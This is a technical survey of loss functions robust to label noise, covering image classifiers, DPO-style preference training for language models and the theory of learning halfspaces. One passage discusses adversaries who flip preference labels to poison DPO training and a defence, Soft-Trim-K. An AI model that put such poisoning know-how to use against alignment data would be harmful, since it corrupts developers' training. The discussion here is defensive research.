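Haddock and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess on balanced classes by varying q in steps of 0.05 with 10 to 40 percent of the training points corrupted. The best value of q was close to 1 − η for every loss they tried. With logistic loss, filtering out somewhat too many points gave better results than filtering out even slightly too few.

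## 2017 onward: Bounded losses in neural networks and preference models

A neural network for classification passes an input through several layers, each of which computes new features from the previous layer's output. The last layer is linear and gives each of k classes a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the class named in the label. With two classes this is the logistic loss, and the margin z is the score of the labelled class minus the score of the other one.

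Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and therefore in the weights of the last layer, but not in the weights of the earlier layers. Training a whole network is a nonconvex problem with almost any loss. For this reason, Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019) call the requirement of a convex output loss "somewhat arbitrary" in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*. Switching to a bounded loss removes an SVM's guarantee of a global minimum, but a network has no such guarantee even with cross-entropy.

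A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of a finished network, so the linear case applies again. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) trains such probes by logistic regression after randomly changing some of the labels. Wrong labels cannot alter frozen features, as *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) points out. They only change the label paired with each feature vector. A mislabelled example with an extreme feature vector can therefore shift the probe's boundary, just as the point at L did on the line.

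### Memorizing a wrong label

A linear classifier with few features can fit a distant mislabeled example only by moving its boundary for the other examples too. A large network can change its prediction for that one example. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can memorize a whole dataset of random labels, and Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns first and fit contradictory labels later. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarizes both results.

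Researchers disagree about how harmful memorization is. *Reason to Rote* (2025) calls memorizing wrong labels benign because it does not significantly impair predictions on clean inputs. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier theoretical result in which memorization turns from benign to harmful once the part of each input specific to that example becomes large enough.

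Label noise greatly reduces accuracy on standard image benchmarks. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used cross-entropy to train an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. At the end of training, its accuracy on clean test images was 90.5 percent without label noise, and 75.3, 58.5, 39.2 and 19.0 percent with 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the training labels changed at random. The accuracies with noise are close to the share of training labels that were still correct, as one would expect from a classifier that copies the label of a single similar training image.

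Stopping training earlier avoids much of this. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, kept the version of the network that did best on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. With 40 percent of labels changed, cross-entropy reached 81.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a larger network, so early stopping may not account for the whole difference.

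### Mean absolute error

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training with the mean absolute error (MAE), which for a softmax output is

2 − 2p.

This loss never exceeds 2. With two classes it equals 2/(1 + e^z), an S-shaped curve known as the sigmoid loss. Its sum over all k possible labels is always 2k − 2, so it satisfies the same symmetry condition as the unhinged loss. Random label noise therefore leaves the best fit unchanged if each wrong label is equally likely and η is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90 percent with ten classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2026) extends the two-class uniqueness result by showing that, under mild conditions, only the unhinged loss is both convex and symmetric with many classes.

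With 60 percent of the MNIST labels changed at random, Ghosh and colleagues' network reached 98.0 percent accuracy with MAE and 58.9 percent with cross-entropy. They also trained a linear classifier on newsgroup posts. On clean labels it reached 78.9 percent with MAE and 80.1 percent with cross-entropy. At the same 60 percent noise rate, those figures fell to 73.2 and 64.4 percent.

The theorem is about the average loss over the whole distribution. In a finite training set, each image usually appears once with one label, and a network that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, brings the MAE to zero. A bounded loss can therefore slow memorization by reducing the influence of examples that the network gets badly wrong, but it doesn't rule memorization out.

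### Pulls on the scores

Raising the score of the labelled class by a small amount raises its predicted probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The size of the loss gradient with respect to this score is therefore p(1 − p) times the steepness of the loss in p. Cross-entropy has steepness 1/p, so its gradient has size 1 − p, which stays close to 1 for a confident mistake, where p is near 0. MAE has steepness 2, so its gradient has size 2p(1 − p), which approaches zero for the same mistake.

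Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy (GCE) is a compromise between the two:

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled class. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals half the mean absolute error (MAE) at q = 1. Its upper limit is 1/q, and its gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit has magnitude p^q(1 − p).

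Amid and colleagues' bi-tempered loss modifies both the logarithm in cross-entropy and the exponential in softmax. They define log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t), which becomes the ordinary logarithm as t approaches 1, and exp_t as its inverse. The probabilities come from exp_t with a temperature t₂ above 1, and the loss uses a temperature t₁ below 1:

−log_t₁(p) − (1 − S)/(2 − t₁),

where S is the sum of all the class probabilities raised to the power 2 − t₁. The first term is GCE with q = 1 − t₁, so the loss never exceeds 1/(1 − t₁). The higher t₂ is, the more slowly a class's probability falls as its score falls.

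They demonstrated the two temperatures on a small network with two-dimensional inputs. When the wrong labels were near the true boundary, ordinary training bent the boundary around them, and raising t₂ to 4 alone prevented this. When the wrong labels were far from the boundary, lowering t₁ to 0.2 was enough. Random noise produced both kinds of error and required both changes.

These are the pulls on the score of the labelled class, with two classes in the case of the bi-tempered loss:

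| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Bi-tempered, t₁ = 0.8, t₂ = 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.063 |

The gradient of GCE with respect to p goes to infinity as p approaches 0, which Wang and colleagues raise as an objection, but its gradient with respect to the score goes to zero. That gradient shrinks more slowly than MAE's, and at p = 0.001 it is four times as large.

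### Slow learning on correct examples

A low p can mean that the label is wrong, or that the network has not yet learned a correctly labelled example. An untrained network gives each of the k classes a probability of about 1/k, so with 1,000 classes even correctly labelled examples start near p = 0.001, where MAE gives them almost no weight. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) attributes the poor fit of such losses to these small initial weights, which shrink further as the number of classes grows.

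Zhang and Sabuncu compared MAE with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With clean labels, MAE never exceeded 38.3 percent accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9 percent after seven passes. In separate runs of 150 passes, with different training settings and 40 percent of the labels changed at random, cross-entropy scored 48.2 percent, MAE 9.0 percent and GCE 61.8 percent. On the same dataset and at the same noise rate, Amid and colleagues reported 62.6 percent for the bi-tempered loss, after searching for the best temperatures, and 53.2 percent for cross-entropy.

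Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated GCE that is constant for p below 0.5, so those examples contribute no gradient. Like the ramp loss, it needs a good starting point, so they trained on all the data for the first 40 passes on CIFAR-10, or 80 on CIFAR-100, before dropping examples.

Another remedy is to change the scores instead of the loss. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, add a constant to the score of the labelled class during training. With 1,000 classes, adding 6.9 raises the initial p from 0.001 to about 0.5 and the pull under MAE from 0.002 to 0.5. The constant is also added for mislabelled examples, so their pull fades only after the network has learned to give their labels very low scores. Staats and colleagues report that this made several bounded losses competitive on WebVision, a collection of over a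 million web images in 1,000 classes.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer losses keep more of MAE's robustness without learning as slowly. Wang and colleagues change cross-entropy to −log(p + a), whose steepness in p varies by a factor of at most (1 + a)/a. They prove that label noise does no harm, in terms of the average loss, if this factor is at most the share of correct labels divided by the share of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80 percent uniform noise, the limit is 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25, so any a of at least 0.8 is enough. In most of their experiments, they combine this loss with a normalized cross-entropy, which speeds up learning.

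*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds losses by adding two terms. The first rewards a high probability for the labelled class and a low probability for the others, and the second compares the labelled class with each other class. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for cross-entropy (CE), GCE and one of the paper's losses, BQF.

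| Training labels | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, GCE | CIFAR-10, BQF | CIFAR-100, CE | CIFAR-100, GCE | CIFAR-100, BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.4% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 71.4% | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| 40% noise, uniform | 58.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
| 80% noise, uniform | 19.2% | 26.3% | 64.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| 40% noise, depends on class | 73.6% | 72.8% | 81.1% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 60.3% |
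| 60% noise, depends on image | 37.2% | 52.7% | 75.8% | 24.7% | 41.8% | 53.5% |
| Mistakes by human annotators | 61.8% | 75.3% | 81.8% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.8% |

BQF is as accurate as cross-entropy on clean labels, so a robust loss no longer has to reduce accuracy there. GCE does reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 labels, and it is no more accurate than cross-entropy when the noise depends on the class. This kind of noise follows a pattern, such as cats labelled as dogs, and Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that networks become confident in the wrong labels.

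The settings matter as much as the choice of loss in some of these comparisons. With 80 percent uniform noise on CIFAR-10, GCE scored 26.3 percent in Hu and Ma's experiments and 42.7 percent in Wang and colleagues'. The gains are smaller on data with natural errors. On Clothing1M, which has a million images with noisy labels in 14 categories, cross-entropy scored 68.0 percent and BQF scored 69.9 percent.

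All of this noise is random or comes from honest mistakes, and nobody placed extreme images in the training set. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about adversarial label changes or bad leverage points.

Many methods for noisy labels also trim, keeping the examples with the lowest loss on the assumption that their labels are correct. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* tested this on frozen features. With 40 percent uniform noise, 95.2 percent of the selected examples had correct labels. This fell by 13 percentage points when the noise depended on the class. Under class-dependent noise, when about 60 percent of the examples were selected, only 68.4 percent of those selected had correct labels. Selecting examples whose label matched the classifier's own prediction was less precise under uniform noise, but its precision fell by only 3 percentage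 points under class-dependent noise.

### A mislabelled preference pair

Developers of language models use the logistic loss to train reward models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The loss is −log σ(z), where z is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which σ(z) is the probability that people choose the preferred answer over the rejected one.

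Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model.

Since −log σ(z) is the logistic loss φ(z), the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to z has magnitude σ(−z). If an annotator marks the wrong answer as preferred and the model scores the other answer much higher, with z = −5, the magnitude is 0.993. At z = −10 it is 0.99995. The loss therefore doesn't reduce a mislabeled pair's influence as the model favors the other answer more strongly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the quality of DPO falls steadily as the share of flipped pairs rises.

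### Corrections that keep the pull constant

The best known robust versions of DPO assume that each pair flips with the same probability η. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO, 2023) averages the losses for the two possible labels, (1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's robust DPO (rDPO, 2024) subtracts instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

((1 − η)φ(z) − ηφ(−z)) / (1 − 2η).

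The logistic loss satisfies φ(−z) = φ(z) + z, so both formulas simplify:

- cDPO: φ(z) + ηz
- rDPO: φ(z) − ηz/(1 − 2η)

The cDPO and rDPO losses each add a linear term to the logistic loss, so both are still convex in z and unbounded. The term in cDPO stops the model from becoming too confident in any pair, but *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) notes that it biases the loss. The term in rDPO removes the bias, so the average loss under random flips at rate η equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. It does so by adding η/(1 − 2η) to the size of the gradient in z for every pair, including mislabelled ones. The correction holds only on average, and only if the flips are random and the learner knows their rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent.

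*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) handles rankings of several answers by adding a penalty for the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current one. It reports better results under noise and little drop in performance on clean data. But with only two answers, when the model disagrees with a pair's labeled ranking, that ranking is itself the worst case, so the penalty does not reduce the pair's influence on training.

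### Losses whose pull fades

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses that satisfy the symmetry condition under random label flips, where the flip rate may differ between the two labels but stays below one half. One such loss is the sigmoid loss σ(−z), whose gradient magnitude, σ(z)σ(−z), approaches zero as mistakes become more confident.

Reliability-weighted DPO gives each pair a weight w and replaces the probability σ(z) with a mixture:

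−log(w·σ(z) + (1 − w)·σ(−z)).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half removes the pair's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. This method averages two probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas cDPO averages two losses. For a fixed w between one half and 1, averaging the probabilities bounds the loss at −log(1 − w). Up to a constant, the loss equals Wang and colleagues' −log(p + a), with a = (1 − w)/(2w − 1).

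The pulls on z compare as follows, with η = 0.1 and w = 0.9. A negative pull lowers z.

| Loss | z = 5 | z = 0 | z = −2 | z = −5 | z = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Reliability-weighted | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

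Reliability-weighted DPO also adjusts the weights during training, so that the fitted model can correct labels that conflict with its rankings. This carries the same risk as starting the ramp loss from a bad fit. If wrong labels have already reversed the model's ranking of some answers, the clean pairs are the ones that conflict with it.

Flip rates in real data probably vary from pair to pair, since people make more mistakes when two answers are close. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability depend on the pair, whereas cDPO uses one rate for all pairs.

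### Flips that an adversary chooses

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who can flip up to K labels of their choice. The proposed defence, Soft-Trim-K, computes a feature vector for each answer and subtracts the rejected answer's vector from the preferred answer's. It ranks the pairs by β times the length of this difference, gives the highest-ranked pairs less weight, and trains with the weighted DPO loss.

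This length is easiest to justify when the score is linear in the features. Flipping a label changes the pair's loss from φ(z) to φ(z) + z, so the gradient with respect to the model's weights changes by exactly β times the difference vector, whatever the current weights are. The adversary does the most damage by flipping pairs with long difference vectors that point in similar directions.

Flipping a label reverses the difference vector but doesn't change its length, so this adversary cannot affect the ranking. Filters based on loss lack this protection. But the ranking also doesn't indicate which labels are wrong. Like the weighted logistic regression that deletes distant points, Soft-Trim-K downweights clean pairs with large differences, which are the most informative, and leaves flipped pairs with small differences at nearly full weight.

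## 2020: A bounded loss compared with every convex loss on Gaussian data

Convex losses can fail when most points lie very close to the boundary, and training with a bounded loss can stop at a bad fit. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) studies both problems on more evenly spread data. It proves that a simple training method with a bounded loss gets within a constant factor of the best possible error rate, and that no convex loss does, even on Gaussian data.

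### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns adversarial label noise and boundaries through the origin, so f(x) = w·x. Let w* be the best such classifier and opt its error rate. The labels can be thought of as coming from w*, with an adversary then flipping a fraction opt of them. A guarantee of O(opt) + ε means an error rate of at most C·opt + ε, where the constant C does not depend on opt or the number of features d. The user can choose any ε above zero, but a smaller ε requires more data.

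The inputs must have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Their projection onto any plane through the origin must also have a density that

- is at least 1/U within some distance R of the origin;
- is at most U everywhere;
- falls off fast enough for the average distance from the origin to be finite.

Gaussian data satisfy these conditions, as do log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm and therefore falls at least exponentially. Some s-heavy-tailed distributions also satisfy them. In these, the probability that a point lies beyond distance r falls only like 1/r^s, with s above 2. None of these distributions has a margin, since some clean points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

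### The sigmoid loss

The bounded loss is the sigmoid

φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(z/σ)), where z = y(w·x) and w has length 1.

Because w has length 1, the size of z is the point's distance from the boundary. The constant σ sets the width of the loss's step from 1 to 0. The loss is steepest at the boundary and less than 3 percent as steep at a distance of 5σ, so only points in a narrow band around the current boundary have much influence.

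Training uses stochastic gradient descent and rescales w to length 1 after each step. At least one of the classifiers produced by these steps has a small gradient, and the learner finds a good one by testing them all on fresh examples. Since opt is unknown, the learner repeats this for several values of σ.

With 99 percent probability, the resulting classifier has an error rate of O(opt) + ε. This requires about d/ε⁴ examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, d/ε⁴ is ten billion.

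### Why training does not get stuck

The proof shows that the gradient is never small at a bad classifier. Suppose w is at an angle θ to w*. In the plane that contains both, most clean points in the band around the current boundary pull w towards w*. Only those near where the two boundaries cross can pull it the wrong way, and their total pull is at most 2Uσ²/sin²θ, which is small once θ is several times σ.

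The flipped points can also push the gradient in the wrong direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound their effect by a constant times √(opt/σ), which is small if σ is large enough relative to opt. The gradient can then be small only if the angle between w and either w* or −w* is at most a constant times σ. Testing w and −w on fresh examples shows which one is close to w*.

Two classifiers at a small angle disagree on a share of inputs proportional to that angle, so the error rate is at most opt + O(σ). Setting σ to a suitable multiple of opt makes this bound O(opt).

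A smaller σ would make this bound tighter, but it would also let the adversary control the labels in the band. On Gaussian data, about 0.8 percent of the points lie within 0.01 of any boundary through the origin. With σ = 0.01 and opt = 0.01, the adversary could flip all of their labels. Flipping a well-chosen share of about 0.54σ is enough to cancel the gradient at a classifier that is perpendicular to w* and so gets half of the inputs wrong. The Massart model rules this out because it makes every point more likely to have the right label than the wrong one, so any sufficiently small σ works.

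Training with the ramp loss got stuck on the 21-point example because there were no points near the bad fit's boundary to correct it. Here, the lower limit on the density guarantees clean points near every boundary through the origin.

### One noise pattern against every convex loss

The noise used to prove the lower bound leaves labels within some distance Z of the origin unchanged. Points beyond Z get the labels of a classifier whose boundary is almost perpendicular to the true one, so about half of their labels are wrong. The same noise pattern works against every decreasing convex loss, whereas Long and Servedio's 2008 construction depends on the loss.

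At w = w*, the sideways pulls of the nearby clean points cancel by symmetry. The distant points pull w to one side, and under a convex loss their pull does not fade with distance, so the total sideways pull is roughly the share of distant points times their distance, or opt·Z. The nearby points resist only in proportion to how far w has turned, so the best fit is at an angle of at least order opt·Z to w*. A penalty on the length of w cannot correct this because it has no sideways pull.

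The tail of the distribution determines Z, because a share of about opt must lie beyond it. Z is of order √log(1/opt) for Gaussian data, log(1/opt) for log-concave data with exponential tails, and (1/opt)^(1/s) for s-heavy tails. Multiplying by opt gives the minimum error of any convex loss, here with constants ignored:

| Distribution | Order of the error | opt = 0.01 | opt = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
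| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | 0.021 | 0.0000037 |
| Log-concave, exponential tails | opt·log(1/opt) | 0.046 | 0.000014 |
| Heavy tails, s = 3 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | 0.046 | 0.0001 |

The sigmoid loss achieves O(opt) in all three cases. On Gaussian data, its advantage grows very slowly as opt shrinks, from a factor of about 2 to about 4 in the table. On heavy-tailed data, it grows from about 5 to 100.

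### The size of the gap at 1 percent noise

The constants in both proofs are too loose to show which loss is better at realistic noise levels. Inserting the Gaussian density into the proof for the sigmoid loss gives an upper bound on error of about two billion times opt. At opt = 0.01, the proof for convex losses shows only that the best fit is at least about 0.002 radians from w*, an angle at which the two classifiers disagree on 0.07 percent of inputs.

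Logistic loss satisfies φ(−z) = φ(z) + z, so it equals the average of φ(z) and φ(−z), minus z/2. That average does not depend on the label, and on Gaussian data its expected value depends only on the length of w. The best direction for w is therefore the direction of the average of y·x, the same as for the unhinged loss.

Without noise, this average points along w* and has length 0.80. Flipping 1 percent of the labels does the most damage when the points are far out along the boundary, more than 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and all pull the average to the same side. This shifts the average sideways by 0.053 and shortens it by 0.016, which turns the classifier by 3.9 degrees. It then misclassifies 2.2 percent of inputs relative to their true labels.

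Under the same noise, the classifier trained with the sigmoid loss at σ = 0.04 turns by only 0.3 degrees and misclassifies 0.16 percent of inputs. An adversary who knew the learner used this loss would flip labels closer to a boundary instead. Repeating the gradient argument with exact Gaussian integrals shows that any fit with zero gradient on the right side misclassifies at most about 1.6 percent of inputs. On Gaussian data with 1 percent of labels flipped, switching to the bounded loss therefore lowers the error by about two percentage points when the noise is designed for the logistic loss, and possibly by less than one if the adversary adapts to each loss.

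The theorem also does not apply if the adversary can move points. Like the ramp loss, the sigmoid loss does not limit the influence of a point that is far from the other data but close to the boundary, and one such point can be enough to change the direction of w.

Real data may also violate the density assumptions. Word counts, for example, are mostly zero and do not fill every plane evenly. Because a user cannot simply trust such an assumption, the learner in *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) first tests whether the data resemble a Gaussian sample in the ways its proof needs, and returns a classifier only if they pass.

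### What logistic regression can guarantee

The lower bound leaves open how much worse than O(opt) convex losses can be on well-behaved data. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss reaches an error of order √opt, up to logarithmic factors, for log-concave data and some other distributions. They choose a distance γ, give up on the points within γ of the best boundary, and treat the rest as data with margin γ. For bounded inputs, this gives an error of about

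opt/γ + (share of points within γ of the boundary).

Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this one multiplies the noise by 1/γ. For log-concave data, the second term is at most 2γ. With opt = 0.01, the bound is smallest at γ = 0.07, where it is 28 percent, ignoring constants. This is much weaker than the 2.2 percent for Gaussian data, partly because the bound covers far more distributions.

For logistic loss, the worst-case error rate is of order √opt. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a bounded, well-behaved distribution on which the best logistic fit has an error rate of at least √opt/(60π). The flipped points keep the length of w at about 1/√opt, so the logistic loss still pulls noticeably on correct points within about √opt of the boundary. The distribution has extra points in two strips of this width, placed so that their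 pulls turn w instead of cancelling. Because of the factor 60π, the bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about 1 in 36,000.

The density of this distribution jumps at the edges of the strips. Ji and colleagues proved that if the density instead changes gradually with direction, the best logistic fit has an error of O(opt) on bounded data, and of order opt times a power of log(1/opt) if the tails are exponential. The first result does not contradict the lower bound for convex losses, which applies only to distributions with points at every distance from the origin. On bounded data whose density changes gradually with direction, the logistic loss therefore achieves the same error as the sigmoid loss, up to a constant factor.

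For well-behaved data without a smooth density, they add a second convex step. Logistic regression first finds a roughly correct direction v. Stochastic gradient descent then minimizes max(0, −z), a hinge loss with its corner at zero, over all w with w·v ≥ 1. This loss is zero for every correctly classified point, so uneven strips of such points no longer turn w. The constraint rules out the useless solution w = 0. The combined method achieves O(opt) + ε on bounded data and O(opt·log(1/opt)) + ε on data with exponential tails. It needs about d/ε² examples, which is a million for 100 features and ε = 0.01, compared with ten billion for the sigmoid loss.

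### Convex losses applied in shrinking bands

Repeated convex fits can reach O(opt) even on unbounded data. Awasthi, Balcan and Long proved this for all log-concave distributions in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013), seven years before the sigmoid result. Their algorithm starts with a rough classifier and keeps only the points in a band around its boundary. It then minimizes a hinge loss, scaled to the band's width, on those points, considering only classifiers close to the current one. Each fit reduces the error by a constant factor, and the algorithm repeats the process with a narrower band.

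Each band excludes the points far on the wrong side of the boundary, which would otherwise dominate the hinge loss. The sigmoid loss has much the same effect with a single objective, because it gives little weight to points outside its band. The lower bound therefore rules out only a single convex fit to all the data.

Awasthi and colleagues also handle malicious noise by adding a step that removes outliers in each band. Their method tolerates a noise rate proportional to the target error ε, whereas a single hinge fit tolerates only a rate of order ε²/√d. *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) handles label noise with a simpler method, based on perceptron-like updates, that also reaches error O(opt) + ε.

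### The cost of reaching opt + ε

A constant factor can matter, because at opt = 0.1 a guarantee of 5·opt is no better than guessing. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2005), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave the first efficient algorithm with error opt + ε under distributional assumptions. It fits a polynomial instead of a linear function to the labels, and runs in polynomial time only if ε is fixed. For Gaussian data with d features, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 100^100, or 10^200.

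A much faster algorithm is unlikely. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that if a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) for any c above zero. Earlier hardness results relied on boundaries that do not pass through the origin. This one holds for boundaries through the origin, the same Gaussian setting in which the sigmoid loss reaches O(opt).

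For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Daniely (2015) found an efficient algorithm that reaches an error of (1 + μ)·opt + ε for any fixed μ above zero. With opt = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, this is 1.1 percent plus ε.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) extended the polynomial approach to nasty noise, where the adversary can also move points. If the adversary corrupts a share η of otherwise clean data, the paper's learner has error at most η + ε. A rule that always gives the same answer for the same input cannot guarantee an error below 2η in general, so some of the classifier's answers are random. The learner also needs unlabelled examples from the clean distribution. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, the running time is again about d^(1/ε²).

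### Boundaries away from the origin

A boundary through the origin splits Gaussian data into two equal classes, but in many practical problems one class is rare. A guarantee of O(opt) error can then be almost meaningless. Suppose 5 percent of inputs are positive and each label flips with probability 0.1. The best classifier has a 10 percent error rate on the noisy labels, and always answering "negative" gives 14 percent, only 1.4 times opt. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) makes this point about existing guarantees for adversarial noise.

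Such guarantees existed for Gaussian data by 2018. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) extended them to all log-concave distributions. The algorithm finds a region where the rare class makes up a substantial share of the points. It then shifts the origin so that a boundary through the origin fits well, and trains with the sigmoid loss inside the region. If the region holds a share p of the data, the noise rate inside it can be up to 1/p times the overall rate. But the mistake rate inside the region is multiplied by about p when it is counted toward the overall rate, so the two factors cancel.

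### Features that are plus or minus one

All of these polynomial-time guarantees require continuous data. If every feature is +1 or −1, the inputs are the corners of a hypercube, and a boundary may have no points near it. For example, when w has only one nonzero weight, every input is at distance 1 from the boundary. The sigmoid loss with a small σ then has almost no gradient, whether or not w classifies accurately.

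*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* gave the first method for this case whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The method first identifies the features that most influence the label. If a few features almost completely determine the label, it finds their weights with a linear program. Otherwise, the many small weights together behave like Gaussian noise, so the method can estimate the large weights with a smooth probability model similar to logistic regression. It then finds the small weights by minimizing a hinge loss, which works because their combined contribution is spread out enough.

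The error guarantee is of order opt^(1/25) + ε, and a similar one holds if the adversary can also move points. If we ignore constants, opt = 0.01 gives an error bound of 0.83, which is worse than guessing, and a bound of 10 percent requires opt = 10^(−25). The exponent may be improvable.

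## 2020 to 2026: When the hinge loss tolerates outliers

The negative theorems about convex losses seem to conflict with how well SVMs often work on badly labelled data. In one of the experiments above, an SVM learned to recognize handwritten zeros with 0.5 percent error even though 10 percent of its training labels were wrong. Talwar calls this robustness surprising and identifies properties of the clean data that explain it. When the data have these properties, minimizing the hinge loss classifies almost every clean point correctly, without any filter or weights.

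### Margins, pancakes and combined pull

Talwar assumes that every input lies within distance 1 of the origin and that the true boundary passes through it. (A constant extra feature can play the part of the intercept.) The learner minimizes the total hinge loss over all w of length at most 1/γ. The guarantee depends on three properties:

- The clean data have a margin. Some classifier w* puts every clean point on the correct side of its boundary, at a distance of at least γ.
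- The clean data have dense pancakes. Replace each input x with y·x, which moves all the clean points to the same side of the true boundary. Then pick any direction and draw a slab perpendicular to it that extends a distance τ to either side of one of these points. This slab is the point's pancake, and it is ρ-dense if it holds at least a share ρ of the clean points. In every direction, all but a share β of the clean points must have ρ-dense pancakes, with τ no larger than γ/2.
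- The outliers have a limited combined pull. Let P be the length of the longest sum of y·x over any subset of them.

With n training points, of which a share η are outliers, the fit correctly classifies every clean point that has a dense pancake if

(1 − η)·ρ·n·√(γ² − τ²) > P.

The error rate on clean data is then at most β, which can be far smaller than η.

### Why a misclassified point would upset the balance

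The proof uses the fact that all pulls cancel at the minimum. Suppose the fit w misclassifies a clean point with a dense pancake in the direction of w. Then the other points in the pancake are at most γ/2 past the fitted boundary on their correct side. Since the norm of w is at most 1/γ, their margins are at most 1/2. The hinge loss has its full slope at these margins, so each of these points pulls on w with its entire vector y·x.

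Each neighbour's pull along the true direction w* is at least γ, because the neighbour is at least that far on the correct side of the true boundary. There are at least (1 − η)ρn neighbours, so their combined pull is at least (1 − η)ρnγ. Every other clean point pulls the same way or not at all. The outliers can pull back by at most P. If P is smaller than the neighbours' combined pull, the pulls cannot cancel, so w cannot be the minimiser.

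This settles the case where w is shorter than 1/γ. If w has reached its maximum length, the limit acts as an extra force along w, so the proof uses the pulls perpendicular to w instead. Each neighbour contributes at least √(γ² − τ²) in that direction, which is at least 87 percent of γ. No clean point pulls the wrong way, because it would have to be more than γ from the fitted boundary on its correct side, where its margin exceeds 1 and the hinge loss is flat. This step requires the angle between w and w* to be acute, which Shen later proved.

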